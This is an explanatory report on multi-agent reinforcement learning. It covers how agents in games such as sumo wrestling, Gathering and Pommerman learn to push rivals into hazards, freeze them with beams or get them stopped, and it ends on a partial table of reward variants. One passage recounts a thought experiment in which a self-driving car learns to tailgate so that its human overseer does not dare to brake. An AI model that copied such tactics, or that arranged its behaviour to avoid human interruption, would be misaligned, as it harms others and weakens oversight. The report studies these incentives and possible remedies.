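# How agents trained to compete learn to push rivals into hazards and interruptions

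## Why harming a rival can pay, and what counts as a case

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simulated bodies to wrestle in a round ring, where an agent wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out. In one training run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent began stepping aside at the edge of the ring. The researchers rewarded winning, but they neither programmed the sidestep nor rewarded it specifically.

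An agent that gets more reward when its rivals do worse can gain by improving its own performance or by lowering theirs. It might steer a rival into a bomb, a wall or the ground, or cause the rival to be frozen, penalized or stopped. The known and suspected cases come from grid games, racing simulators, simulated air combat, evolved programs and, most recently, language models that run competing businesses.

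### Agents, rewards and games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) describe how agents begin by acting at random and improve over many episodes. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game of chess. The agent maximizes the total reward it collects, usually with a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

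The standard model for several agents learning in the same environment is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. At each step, all the agents act at once, each choosing from its own set of actions. Their joint action and the current state determine the probability of each next state, and each agent receives a reward from its own reward function. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version in which each agent sees only part of the state. Agent *i* looks for the policy that maximizes the expected sum of γ^t · r(i,t) over all time steps *t*, where γ is the discount factor and r(i,t) is the agent's reward at step *t*.

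Other agents affect this sum mostly through the state. In Bansal and colleagues' formal setup, an agent's reward is a function of only the state and its own action. A rival's shove can still make the victim lose the match, because it changes the state.

How much agents' interests conflict depends on how their reward functions are related. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) distinguishes cooperative settings, where agents share one reward, from competitive ones, where individual rewards sum to zero, and mixed-motive ones, where agents have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Chess is zero-sum if the winner receives +1 and the loser –1. Adding a constant to one player's reward breaks the exact sum, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this typically leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged. Albrecht and colleagues describe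 driving as mixed-motive, since every driver wants to arrive early and none wants a collision.

Practical games often don't fit labels such as "zero-sum" neatly. In the sumo game, the winner receives +1000 and the loser –1000, which is zero-sum, but both agents receive –1000 for a draw. Two evenly matched wrestlers therefore share an interest in avoiding a draw. In zero-sum games with three or more players, an agent that harms a rival may not benefit, because another player may gain instead.

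In this report, a competitive reward is any reward that rises when a rival does worse. A reward for winning fits this definition, and a reward for collecting a limited resource can too. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a grid game called Gathering, in which a player earns 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple then disappears for a while. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a set number of frames. The hits themselves don't change either player's score, but the shooter has the apples to itself until the other player returns.

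### Who the agent trains against

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, though some researchers use the term more loosely for agents that only share a learning algorithm. According to Albrecht and colleagues, an agent that plays itself learns to exploit the weaknesses in its own play and then to eliminate them. An agent can therefore learn both how to disrupt an opponent and how to defend against that disruption in the same training run.

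*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training only against the newest opponent can fail or converge slowly for lack of diversity. The usual remedy is an opponent population, a pool of different policies from which opponents are drawn during training. Fictitious self-play draws uniformly from all earlier versions. League training also assigns roles to some agents. Main agents train against themselves and all previous members of the pool, main exploiters are trained to find the best response to the main agents, and league exploiters train against all previous agents.

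The choice of opponents changes what agents learn. Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents on several schedules, then matched them against one another. Humanoids trained only against the latest opponent won 25 percent of their games on average, while those trained against opponents from the more recent half of the training history won 63 percent. For the four-legged "ant" body, drawing opponents from the whole history worked best, winning 50 percent of games, compared with 34 percent for the latest-opponent schedule. The researchers suspect that an ant from early in training, though it moves almost randomly, is still a decent opponent in a small ring, whereas a humanoid from early in training cannot stand. If so, humanoids learn little about knocking a rival over from these early opponents, because they fall without being pushed.

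They also saw agents overfit after long training, doing well against the type of opponent they had trained against but poorly against opponents from a run with a different random seed. In what Zhang and colleagues call a non-transitive game, policy A can beat B and B can beat C while A fails to beat C, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a tactic that reliably defeats one rival may be useless against another.

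### Three ways to bring a rival down

A hazard is a part of the environment that harms or eliminates any agent that meets it, such as a bomb, a wall, a minimum altitude or the edge of a sumo ring. An interruption is an event in which a person, a referee or the rules temporarily take control or time away from an agent. A forcing tactic is behaviour that benefits an agent by making a rival more likely to meet a hazard, suffer an interruption or fail through its own actions.

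When there is a hazard, the attacker only has to influence where the rival goes, by pushing it, blocking an exit, or getting it to charge and then moving aside. But a hazard such as a wall harms any agent that hits it, and the attacker usually has to go near the wall to put a rival into it.

Either a rule or a person can interrupt an agent. The simplest case is the beam in Gathering, where a rule suspends any player hit twice. The equivalent in a race would be getting the stewards to penalize a competitor. Human intervention is less predictable, and in the best-known illustration an agent learns to prevent an interruption rather than cause one. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both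 cars earn reward for speed, and Bob's loses a little if it follows too closely. Adam sometimes takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to tailgate.

Bob's car gains from the absence of an interruption, so the example is not a forcing tactic as defined above. It does show that a learner can pick up the connection between its own position and another person's decision to intervene, and a tactic for getting a rival stopped would need the same connection. El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider a malicious Adam, who brakes to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. As a remedy, they propose a learning process whose updates do not depend on the interruptions.

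A rival can also fail without a hazard or a referee. Its policy may respond badly to situations it rarely or never met in training, and an opponent can sometimes create such situations just by how it moves. In the penalty shootout that Bansal and colleagues built, the kicker learned to move quickly left and right once it was close to the ball, which they interpret as an attempt to fool the defender. If the defender then goes the wrong way, it fails because of how its own policy responded to the kicker's movements.

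These routes overlap in practice. An agent that sidesteps in sumo exploits its rival's choice to charge, but the danger to the rival is the edge of the ring, so the case fits best under hazards.

### Where ordinary competition ends

A win counts as a case only if the winner did something to its rival. Bansal and colleagues also built a game called Run to Goal, in which two agents start face to face and the first to reach the far side wins. The humanoids mostly avoided each other and ran as fast as they could, while the ants learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs. Both bodies had the same scoring, in which one agent's victory cost the other 1000 points, but only the ants did something to their rivals.

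A useful test is whether an action would still help the agent if it had no effect on what the rival can do. A faster sprint would still help win a race, but a kick at the opponent's legs would not. By this test, eating the last apple in Gathering is ordinary competition, even though it leaves none for the other player, while firing the beam is not. Some cases are harder to classify. A racing car that takes the best line through a corner also denies that line to the car behind, so one would need to know whether the lead car would have taken it on an empty track.

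Forcing also differs from spite. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating the preferences of others, at least under some conditions, where "terminal" means wanted for its own sake. A forcing tactic doesn't require this preference. An agent in Gathering can fire at its neighbour because shooting led to more apples, and it would have no reason to fire if removing the neighbour gained it nothing.

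### A small model of when harm pays

The following model is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that an agent's reward consists of its own score plus *w* times whatever its rival loses, where *w* lies between 0 and 1. At *w* = 0 the rival's losses count for nothing in themselves, and at *w* = 1 they count in full, as in a two-player zero-sum game. The agent can try a tactic that works with probability *p* and then inflicts a loss *L* on the rival. Success also brings a side gain *g*, the benefit of having the rival out of the way. The attempt costs *c* in time or effort, and with probability *q* it exposes the agent itself to a loss *H*. On average the tactic pays when

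p(wL + g) > c + qH

If L = 10, p = 0.3, c = 1, q = 0.1 and H = 10, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. With no side gain, the left-hand side is 3*w*, so the tactic is worthwhile only when *w* is above about 0.67. With a side gain of 4, the left-hand side becomes 3*w* + 1.2, and the threshold drops to about 0.27. With a side gain of 7, the tactic is narrowly worthwhile even at *w* = 0 (2.1 against 2).

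Scarcity can therefore make harm profitable even when the reward includes little or no explicit rivalry. In Gathering, *w* = 0 and *g* is above 0, because the only reason to tag the other player is competition over the apples. Leibo and colleagues found that agents fired more where apples were scarce.

Different people control the other quantities in the inequality. The designer sets *w*, sometimes without intending to. Even if a game rewards each player only for its own score, a tournament that ranks players against the opponents they meet gives them a reason to lower those opponents' scores. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, playing every match across the groups and ranking each entrant only within its own group, so that an opponent's score doesn't affect an entrant's rank. This makes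 the tournament somewhat less informative. For training, Macé and colleagues similarly suggest avoiding selecting agents on relative performance in tasks with several agents.

Designers can also change the right-hand side with a shaped reward, an extra reward or penalty that guides learning. A collision penalty that raises *c* from 1 to 2 lifts the threshold in the example with *g* = 4 from about 0.27 to 0.6. The rival can lower *p* by learning to dodge. If *p* falls to 0.2 and there is no side gain, the tactic breaks even at *w* = 1 and produces a net loss at every lower weight. In self-play the rival is usually learning too, so a tactic may stop being worthwhile partway through a training run.

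### Finding the tactic in the first place

The inequality shows whether a tactic would benefit an agent that already had it, but to learn the tactic, an agent must first try the behaviour by chance and then connect it with the reward.

Agents can take a very long time to stumble on the benefit of harming a rival. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that mathematical guarantees for common learning methods assume agents visit every state and try every action in it infinitely often, which is far from what happens in real training runs. Bansal and colleagues judged the chance of winning most of their games by random movement to be tiny, since an agent that cannot stand cannot push a rival out of a ring. So they began with a shaped reward for basics such as standing and moving, and gradually replaced it with the reward for winning. The agents typically spent only 10 to 15 percent of training on the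 shaped reward.

Some sumo agents kept the shaped reward throughout training. They were also rewarded for winning, so throwing the opponent out would have earned them reward too. They learned to stand and move toward the centre of the arena, but lost by a clear margin to agents whose shaped reward had faded. The rules allowed both groups to use a better tactic, which the agents that kept the shaped reward failed to find.

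The other obstacle is credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward. In Gathering, neither the first nor the second hit with the beam brings points. The shooter earns points only by collecting apples, some of which it would have collected anyway. Delay also weakens the signal. Leibo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an apple now.

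Working out what caused a reward is even harder with more agents, because each one is another possible cause, as Albrecht and colleagues point out. One way to handle this is to compare the reward with what would have followed if a particular agent had done nothing or taken some default action, and to credit that agent with the difference. But many environments have no obvious default. For a car at 200 kilometres an hour, "doing nothing" is itself a decision that affects everyone nearby.

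### What would show that an agent has learned to force a rival

When a rival hits a wall beside a trained agent, the agent may not have learned to push it there. The rival may simply be bad at corners, or either agent may have been taking a random action, as many training methods sometimes require. Agents competing for the same ground also collide by accident. The humanoids in Run to Goal, for example, occasionally ran into each other hard and then tried to recover, which does not look deliberate. A clip from a highlights video shows that something happened once, but not how often.

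A forcing tactic is a behaviour that makes a rival more likely to fail and benefits the agent for that reason. A single crash is not evidence that a behaviour does either.

The basic evidence for the claim about chances is how often the rival crashes, compared with how often the same rival crashes when it faces an untrained agent, an agent that learned alone, or nobody. How the frequency is calculated also matters. Leibo and colleagues counted how often players fired the beam and divided by the time both were in play. Without that division, an agent that removed its opponent quickly might look peaceful, because it would spend much of the episode with nobody to shoot at.

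Sample size also matters, though it is easier to get right. Bansal and colleagues averaged their comparisons over 800 games, so the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.8 percentage points. But they report that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviours, so even 800 games with one trained agent provide very little evidence about whether a second training run would produce the same tactic.

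An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and compares the results, can show which route applies. For example, an experimenter could remove the edge of the sumo ring and see whether the sidestep becomes rarer. Removing the edge after training tests whether the finished policy responds to it, while retraining without the edge tests whether the agent needed it to learn the move.

Experiments that change the reward most directly test the claim that an agent can gain by harming a rival. If researchers retrain the agent so that it no longer gains from the rival's losses, behaviour that was rewarded only through those losses should fade. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) did something close to this with the video game Pong in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*. They changed the reward scheme step by step, which amounts to lowering *w* in the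 model, and play moved from competitive to collaborative as the incentive to cooperate grew. An agent trained on a different reward may also be a weaker player, and a weak player causes fewer crashes whatever its reward, so it helps to check that the agent's other skills have held up.

By these standards, the sumo sidestep is only a plausible candidate, because the evidence is a description of one run. The case for tagging in Gathering is much stronger, because Leibo and colleagues measured how often agents fired and found that the rate changed with the supply of apples and with how long a tagged player stayed out. The example of Adam and Bob's cars is a thought experiment, so it counts as theory.

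## Pommerman: getting opponents killed by bombs, including their own

Pommerman is a research version of the 1983 console game Bomberman. Its bombs kill anyone within reach, including the player that laid them, whereas the beam in Gathering never harms the player that fires it. An agent can win by bombing its opponents, by getting them killed with their own bombs, or by staying out of the way until they blow themselves up. The game rewards waiting for an accident as much as the other two, although waiting isn't a forcing tactic.

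### The rules

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) describes a board of 11 by 11 cells with one agent in each corner. At every step, each agent moves one cell, stays put or lays a bomb. Some walls are permanent, and others are wooden and can be cleared only by bombs. Wooden walls separate the agents at the start, so an agent has to set off bombs close to itself before it can reach another agent.

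A bomb explodes after 10 steps and sends flames along its row and column. The flames last two steps, kill any agent they touch, destroy wooden walls and set off other bombs. Each agent starts with one bomb, which it can use again after the explosion. Half of the wooden walls hide power-ups, which provide an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs. An agent with the kick ability can walk into a bomb to send it sliding, one cell per step, until the bomb hits a wall, another bomb or a player.

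In the free-for-all version, the last survivor wins. In the team version, agents in opposite corners are partners, each sees only the cells around it, and a team wins when both opponents are dead. If both teams still have a living member after 800 steps, the game is a draw. Agents receive a reward only when the game ends.

### Kicking, cornering and blocking

Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, trained free-for-all agents by starting them near the end of a recorded game and gradually moving the starting point back to the opening. The method uses the recorded positions but not the recorded player's moves, so an agent can play differently. These agents learned to lay bombs and then kick them at opponents. In the paper that introduced the game, Resnick and colleagues write that not even novice human players attempt this, and that the agents had a high success rate with it.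 This is the researchers' own observation, and they give no count of kicks or kills and no comparison with agents that could not kick.

Agents also learned to use opponents' bombs. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) describes Navocado, the top learning agent in a team competition at the NeurIPS 2018 machine-learning conference. Peng and colleagues noticed that the agents kicked opponents' bombs more readily than their own. They reason that laying a bomb is dangerous, and that kicking lets an agent put someone else's bomb in the right place. They also mention agents "tempting" an opponent into being killed by its own bomb, apparently by staying close while the opponent tried to bomb them.

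These observations also come from watching games, but one measurement is relevant. The researchers allowed kicking only in the last of four training stages, and during that stage the average game length fell from about 500 steps to 400. Allowing kicking partway through training resembles an ablation, but the agents were also still learning, so kicking may not account for the whole drop. We also can't tell from game length which side died or whose bomb killed it.

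Evidence for cornering comes mainly from Skynet, which finished second among the learning agents at the same competition. In *Skynet*, Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) trained the agent against SmartRandomNoBomb, an opponent that never lays bombs and moves at random, except that rules stop it from moving into flames or into a cell with no way out. They report that this opponent helped Skynet learn to pursue rivals and use the layout of the walls to corner them.

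Again they didn't count how often opponents were cornered, but the win rate gives an indirect measure. An opponent that refuses every fatal move should die only when it has no safe move left or when a kicked bomb kills it, since Skynet's version of the rules treated moving bombs as stationary. Skynet's win rate against a team of these opponents never reached 20 percent. If most of those wins were traps, Skynet trapped both opponents in fewer than one game in five.

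In *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) also saw their agent lay several bombs to form a trap. They mapped where it placed bombs over 50 games against each type of opponent, but the map doesn't show whether any bomb cut off an escape.

Pommerman comes with a scripted opponent called SimpleAgent, which hunts for enemies and lays bombs near them. Gao and colleagues report that it is "not difficult" to train an agent that never lays a bomb and still beats SimpleAgent by standing diagonally next to it, so that SimpleAgent gets stuck on the bomb it has just laid. This probably works because flames travel only along a bomb's row and column. The nearest safe cell is therefore often the diagonal one that the trained agent is blocking.

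Blocking SimpleAgent this way is the clearest forcing tactic in Pommerman, because standing there would be pointless if it didn't affect where SimpleAgent could go. The only evidence is the researchers' report, without a win rate or a count of how often SimpleAgent dies on its own bomb when nobody is blocking it.

### Why many agents stop laying bombs

Before an agent can learn any of the bombing tactics, it has to survive its own bombs. Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how likely a beginner is to do so. They assume that the agent has just laid its only bomb and picks at random among moving in four directions and staying put, while nothing else on the board moves. Let N(p, t) be the number of action sequences that leave the agent in cell p after t steps. On open ground away from the bomb,

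N(p, t) = N(p, t – 1) + the sum of N(q, t – 1) over the four neighbouring cells q

because the agent must either have stayed in p or have come from next door. Walking into a wall counts as staying, and the agent cannot return to the bomb's cell once it has left. Dividing N(p, t) by 5^t gives the probability of being in each cell. Adding up the probabilities for the cells in flames gives the chance of death.

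The four agents on a typical starting board died 39, 38, 46 and 38 percent of the time. In the best case, an empty board with the bomb in the middle, the agent still dies 16 percent of the time. In the worst case, a long corridor, only one of the 5^9 (nearly 2 million) possible action sequences leads to safety.

An agent needs more than one bomb to get anywhere. If it dies with probability x each time and must lay k bombs, its chance of killing itself along the way is

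1 – (1 – x)^k

With x = 0.4 and k = 8, which Gao and colleagues consider a realistic number of bombs for clearing a path to the enemy, the formula gives 1 – 0.6^8, or about 98 percent. Even the best-case figure of 16 percent for every bomb gives 75 percent. The formula assumes that the agent learns nothing between bombs, but the few agents that survive by luck are not rewarded until their opponents are dead.

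Suppose a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss –1, and that the game would otherwise end in a draw. Laying one bomb and then moving at random lowers the agent's score by 0.4 on average, while laying none leaves it at 0. In the inequality from the previous section, *q* therefore starts at about 0.4, before the agent has learned any tactic that could make bombs useful. As a result, training often leads to a policy of never laying bombs. This policy is a local optimum, meaning that small changes make it worse even though much better policies exist. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a common outcome. It is also hard to leave, because an agent that lays no bombs gets no practice at escaping them.

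Agents can stop using bombs even after learning to use them. Meisheri and colleagues first trained a network to copy SimpleAgent, which lays bombs routinely, and then improved the copy with reinforcement learning. One version, which the researchers nicknamed "Cautious", went straight into games against SimpleAgent without extra help. It stopped laying bombs altogether, even to break wooden walls, and so spent its games in its own quarter of the board. It won mostly because opponents killed themselves or its partner killed them.

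The delay before a bomb explodes adds to the difficulty. Peng and colleagues began training with a discount factor of 0.5, at which a reward 10 steps away counts for about 0.1 percent of its value, so the agent had almost no incentive to lay a bomb for a later kill. At 0.99, the same reward keeps about 90 percent of its value. Agents with low discount factors tended to learn reactions such as running from explosions, and the researchers raised the factor during training to encourage longer plans. An agent that did not learn the basic skill of bombing wooden walls early on could still learn to kick bombs or bait opponents, but it never learned the basic skill later, even when the researchers restored the original factor.

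Most successful teams changed how agents explore. In their study of exploration, Gao and colleagues wrote a module that looks ahead and removes actions certain to end in death, then trained agents with and without it against opponents that never moved. The agent without the module won none of about 400,000 games over five days. The agent with it learned to clear walls, approach its targets and kill them. This is a proper ablation, but it tests an aid to learning rather than a tactic for forcing opponents into danger.

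An agent can learn to stay alive without learning to kill its opponents. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a planner that simulates possible futures before each move. On a smaller board with one motionless opponent, the planner killed itself in only 4 of 200 games, but it won just 88 and drew the other 108. Agents that imitated this planner for part of their training learned faster than agents that explored alone, and the planner helped mainly by showing them safe moves.

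### Wins the learner did not cause

If an opponent blows itself up while the learner is wandering about elsewhere, the learner still receives the full reward for winning. Training then makes the learner's recent moves more likely, although they had nothing to do with the result. Gao and colleagues call this reward "deceptive" in both of their papers. Team play makes the problem worse, because an agent that kills one opponent and then dies from its own bomb still receives the winner's reward if its partner kills the other opponent.

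Meisheri and colleagues published results that can be used to estimate how often teams lose to their own bombs. They matched a team of SimpleAgent imitators against a team that never moved or laid a bomb, for about 1,000 games. The motionless team won 15.6 percent of them. Since it laid no bombs, the imitators must have killed themselves or each other in those games.

The researchers then added a correction that broke the imitators out of repetitive movements, such as stepping left and right forever. The imitators won far more often, but the motionless team's share of wins also rose, to 34 percent, presumably because more active players laid more bombs and got caught by them. When the researchers instead used a filter that blocked steps into an imminent explosion, the motionless team's share fell to 0.9 percent. How many accidental wins a learner gets therefore depends heavily on who it trains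 against.

Skynet's shaped reward gave an agent 0.5 for every enemy death, whoever caused it. The team lacked the information to reward only deaths caused by the agent's own bombs, because an agent in the team game sees only part of the board and often cannot tell who laid the bomb that exploded. The researchers suggest that a modified game could record who laid or kicked each bomb.

Such records would still miss the diagonal block, because SimpleAgent is killed by its own bomb, which nobody has kicked. A reward based on who laid or kicked the bomb would count this death as an accident, while the ordinary reward is the same for accidents and forced deaths. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether SimpleAgent would have escaped if the other agent had stood elsewhere.

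Gao and colleagues instead prevented these accidents by training Skynet against opponents that laid no bombs. Skynet first played motionless opponents, learning to approach, lay a bomb and get away, and won about 70 percent of those games. It then played SmartRandomNoBomb opponents. Because they could not blow themselves up, Skynet was no longer rewarded for their mistakes with bombs, and the rewards for wins became much more informative.

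Skynet won fewer than 20 percent of these games and drew nearly all the rest, and a draw gave a reward of zero. The researchers name the draws as one reason the agent learned slowly. Each iteration contained 120 games, so the agent they submitted, from iteration 955, had played roughly 115,000 games at this stage, most of them draws.

### Do the tactics work on other opponents?

The diagonal block depends on a flaw in SimpleAgent's script, and Gao and colleagues state that a policy that learns to exploit this flaw does not generalize to other types of opponent. They give no win rates for that policy, but they do for Skynet, which won about 70 percent of its games against a SimpleAgent team and about 10 percent against a team of CautiousAgents, counting draws as games not won. CautiousAgent (unrelated to the "Cautious" agent above) is identical to SimpleAgent except that it lays a bomb only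 when the bomb is certain to kill.

That change alone made a weak opponent strong. The comparison is close to an ablation of the opponent, and it suggests that many of Skynet's wins over SimpleAgent depended on carelessly laid bombs. It cannot show how many of those wins came from accidents and how many Skynet forced, because an opponent that lays fewer bombs also gives Skynet fewer chances to trap it with one of its own.

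A 70 percent win rate against SimpleAgent is poor evidence that an agent has learned a tactic. The agents in Gao and colleagues' exploration study had trained only against motionless opponents, so they had no chance to learn to block, bait or chase anyone. As a team, they still won 69, 65 and 76 games in three trials of 100 games each against SimpleAgents.

By contrast, the best agent trained by Meisheri and colleagues clearly learned to kill opponents itself. It trained first against motionless opponents, then against SimpleAgents that could not lay bombs, and finally against ordinary SimpleAgents. With its movement correction and safety filter switched on, its team won 77.8 percent of games against both ordinary and bombless SimpleAgents, even though the bombless ones could not kill themselves. But the bombless opponents also couldn't leave their own quarter of the board, which may have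 made them easier to find and offset the lack of accidental suicides. Against Skynet, which it had not faced in training, the same team won 45 percent of games, lost 13 percent and drew most of the rest.

### Training against a population

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, combined a similar sequence of easy opponents with self-play in a population. To prevent the agent from giving up on bombs, they blended two rewards:

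total reward = α · (exploration reward) + (1 – α) · (game reward), with α = 1 – tanh(1.2x)

Here x is the average number of enemies that die per game. When none die, α is 1 and the agent earns only the exploration reward, which includes 0.005 for each bomb it lays and no penalty for dying. When an average of one enemy dies per game, α falls to about 0.17 and the game reward dominates. The game reward is +1 for each dead enemy and –1 for dying or drawing, so an agent can no longer safely play for a draw by never laying bombs. The researchers also trained a comparison agent whose exploration reward shrank on a fixed schedule. It never got past the second type of opponent, which moved around and dodged bombs, although they note that tuning the schedule might have helped.

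In the self-play stage, five learning agents and three scripted ones played each other for 200 million steps. Stronger agents were more likely to serve as opponents, and a stronger learner could replace any learner whose win rate fell below 45 percent. The learners' Elo ratings rose from 1040 to 1160, a gap at which the new versions would be expected to score about two-thirds of the points against the old ones.

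The finished agent won 98.85 percent of its games against SimpleAgent, 96.23 percent against Skynet, 88.33 percent against Navocado and 87.69 percent against Neoteric, a scripted agent that finished fourth in the 2019 competition. Unlike the diagonal block, its strategy worked against several quite different opponents. But it won only 30 percent against dypm, an agent that searches through future moves, and between 1.75 and 8.89 percent against five others that use search or communicate with their partners.

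Huynh and colleagues say that after self-play their agents kicked bombs toward enemies and trapped enemies with them, but like the 2018 papers, they don't report how often this happened. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of training in a population, because Peng and colleagues had already trained Navocado in a pool of eight learning agents and a scripted one, and the 2024 agent also differed in its reward, opponents and amount of training. The 2024 agent was still rewarded for every dead enemy regardless of the cause, but it probably won by accident less often against a population of agents that had learned to dodge than it would have against a pool full of SimpleAgents.

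Language models have approached the game differently, by writing programs to play it. *CATArena* (2025), a benchmark in which coding agents' programs compete, includes Pommerman as one of its harder games. Almost all of the resulting strategies were ineffective, and some programs laid bombs and failed to get away. In one round shown in the paper, the programs written by Claude and OpenAI models stood still, Gemini's moved to a better position and then stopped, and Qwen's wandered at random. None of the behaviour the paper describes amounts to a tactic against a rival, though newer models may do better.

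## Freezing rivals when resources are scarce

Beginners in Pommerman often die from their own first bomb. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game described earlier, firing the beam takes an agent only a little time, so even a clumsy learner can try it thousands of times. This let Leibo and colleagues study what makes agents use a weapon once they have one.

### The game and the learning method

Two agents move around a small grid for 1,000 steps per episode. At each step, an agent can move one cell in any direction, turn left or right, fire a beam straight ahead, or stand still. Two hits tag a rival. Leibo and colleagues varied how many steps a tagged agent stays out and how many steps an apple takes to grow back, which makes apples scarce or plentiful.

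Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, or DQN. This is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. Training corrects the estimates using stored experience:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) – Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received for the step, s′ is the situation it ended up in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of each correction, and γ is the discount factor.

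Firing never brings a reward by itself, but this rule can still give it a high value. When an agent collects apples alone, its estimates rise for situations without the rival. A second hit leads to such a situation, so the estimate for that hit rises too, and eventually so does the estimate for the first hit.

The agents began by acting entirely at random, firing on about one step in eight. The random share of their actions fell to 10 percent over training. Each agent treated its rival as part of the environment and did not reason about what the rival was learning.

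### When agents fired

Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when time-outs were long. These differences appeared early in the 40 million steps of training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the apple supply and the length of the time-out both matter. Suppose that an agent can pick up at most one apple every two steps, that a time-out lasts 25 steps, and that chasing and aiming take 10 steps. If the map grows one apple every four steps and two agents share them equally, each collects one every eight steps. Removing the rival doubles that rate for 25 steps, so the agent gains about 3.1 apples but misses about 1.3 during the chase. If the map instead grows an apple every step, removing the rival gains nothing because each agent is already collecting as fast as it can, and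 the agent misses five apples during the chase. If apples are scarce but the time-out lasts only 10 steps, the gain equals the loss.

A tagged agent loses only time, so the beam works as an interruption, which the shooter can impose without needing anyone else to enforce it. The suspension benefits the shooter only because it leaves apples that the rival would have taken. The strongest evidence for this is that when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, even the agents that gave the most weight to future rewards did not learn to attack.

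When apples were scarcer, patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) fired more than impatient ones. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because the extra apples come only after an agent tags its rival. They also changed how much past experience each agent stored for training, from 100,000 steps to a million. Agents that stored more fired less. The researchers think this is because extra experience improves an agent's dodging more than its aim.

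Larger neural networks fired more at every level of scarcity, as Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) note in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. An agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to hit a moving rival it has to account for the rival's position, which a small network may do less well. The same researchers also built a hunting game called Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more if both are close by when one catches the prey. Larger networks cooperated more in this game because hunting together was the harder skill, so the results do not show that more capable agents are generally more aggressive.

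Leibo and colleagues also tested whether agents gained more from peace or aggression by playing peaceful policies, trained with plentiful apples, against aggressive ones, trained with scarce apples, and comparing their average rewards. Most of the settings where individual and joint interests conflicted were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent did better by being aggressive whatever its rival did, but both did better in peace than if both were aggressive. One reason for aggression was greed, since a lone aggressor could take all the apples. The other was fear, since a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, while two aggressive agents typically each get some by taking turns removing each other.

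### Larger groups and weaker beams

In larger groups, tagging can disappear and come back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put 12 agents in a game where apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch stripped bare. A single tag removes an agent for 25 steps. The agents first gave up tagging, which brought them no benefit, and became so good at harvesting that they wiped out the apples about halfway through each episode. They started tagging rivals to keep them off the last apples only after that, and later did so when apples were more abundant too. The total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, because fewer agents were picking at any one time. In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could tag. It held a small territory and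 collected more apples than the others, which is direct evidence that tagging benefits the agent that does it.

How often agents fire also depends on what a hit does to the victim and who the opponent is. In a version of the Harvest game in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves the victim to a random starting point, and use of the beam fell towards zero with all but two of the algorithms. This fits the idea that the shooter gains from the victim's absence, although some of the algorithms also aim at fairness, which could discourage firing by itself. In the game CleanUp-Lite, used in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), hits during training rose from about 3,300 when agents of the same kind played each other to about 12,000 (±5,000) when a variant that could switch strategy played an agent trained with a different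 algorithm. Attempted shots rose by a larger factor, from 11,000 to 60,000, so the share that hit fell from about 30 to 20 percent. Leibo and colleagues counted shots rather than hits in Gathering, so their figures may exaggerate how much more often the aggressive agents removed a rival.

### A survival arena where a kill can end the game

The reward in Gathering stayed the same throughout, and only the surroundings changed. Fanti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, did roughly the opposite. The agents in this arena have health points, a short-range weapon and healing items to pick up. A circular safe zone shrinks in stages until it vanishes, and agents outside it steadily lose health. Fanti trained two agents in each of four free-for-all variants, for 10 million steps per variant:

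| Variant | Each step alive | Each step dead | Killing the rival | Own death | Episode ends when | Breakable boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | both agents are dead | no |
| 2 | +1 | –1 | 0 | 0 | only one agent is left | no |
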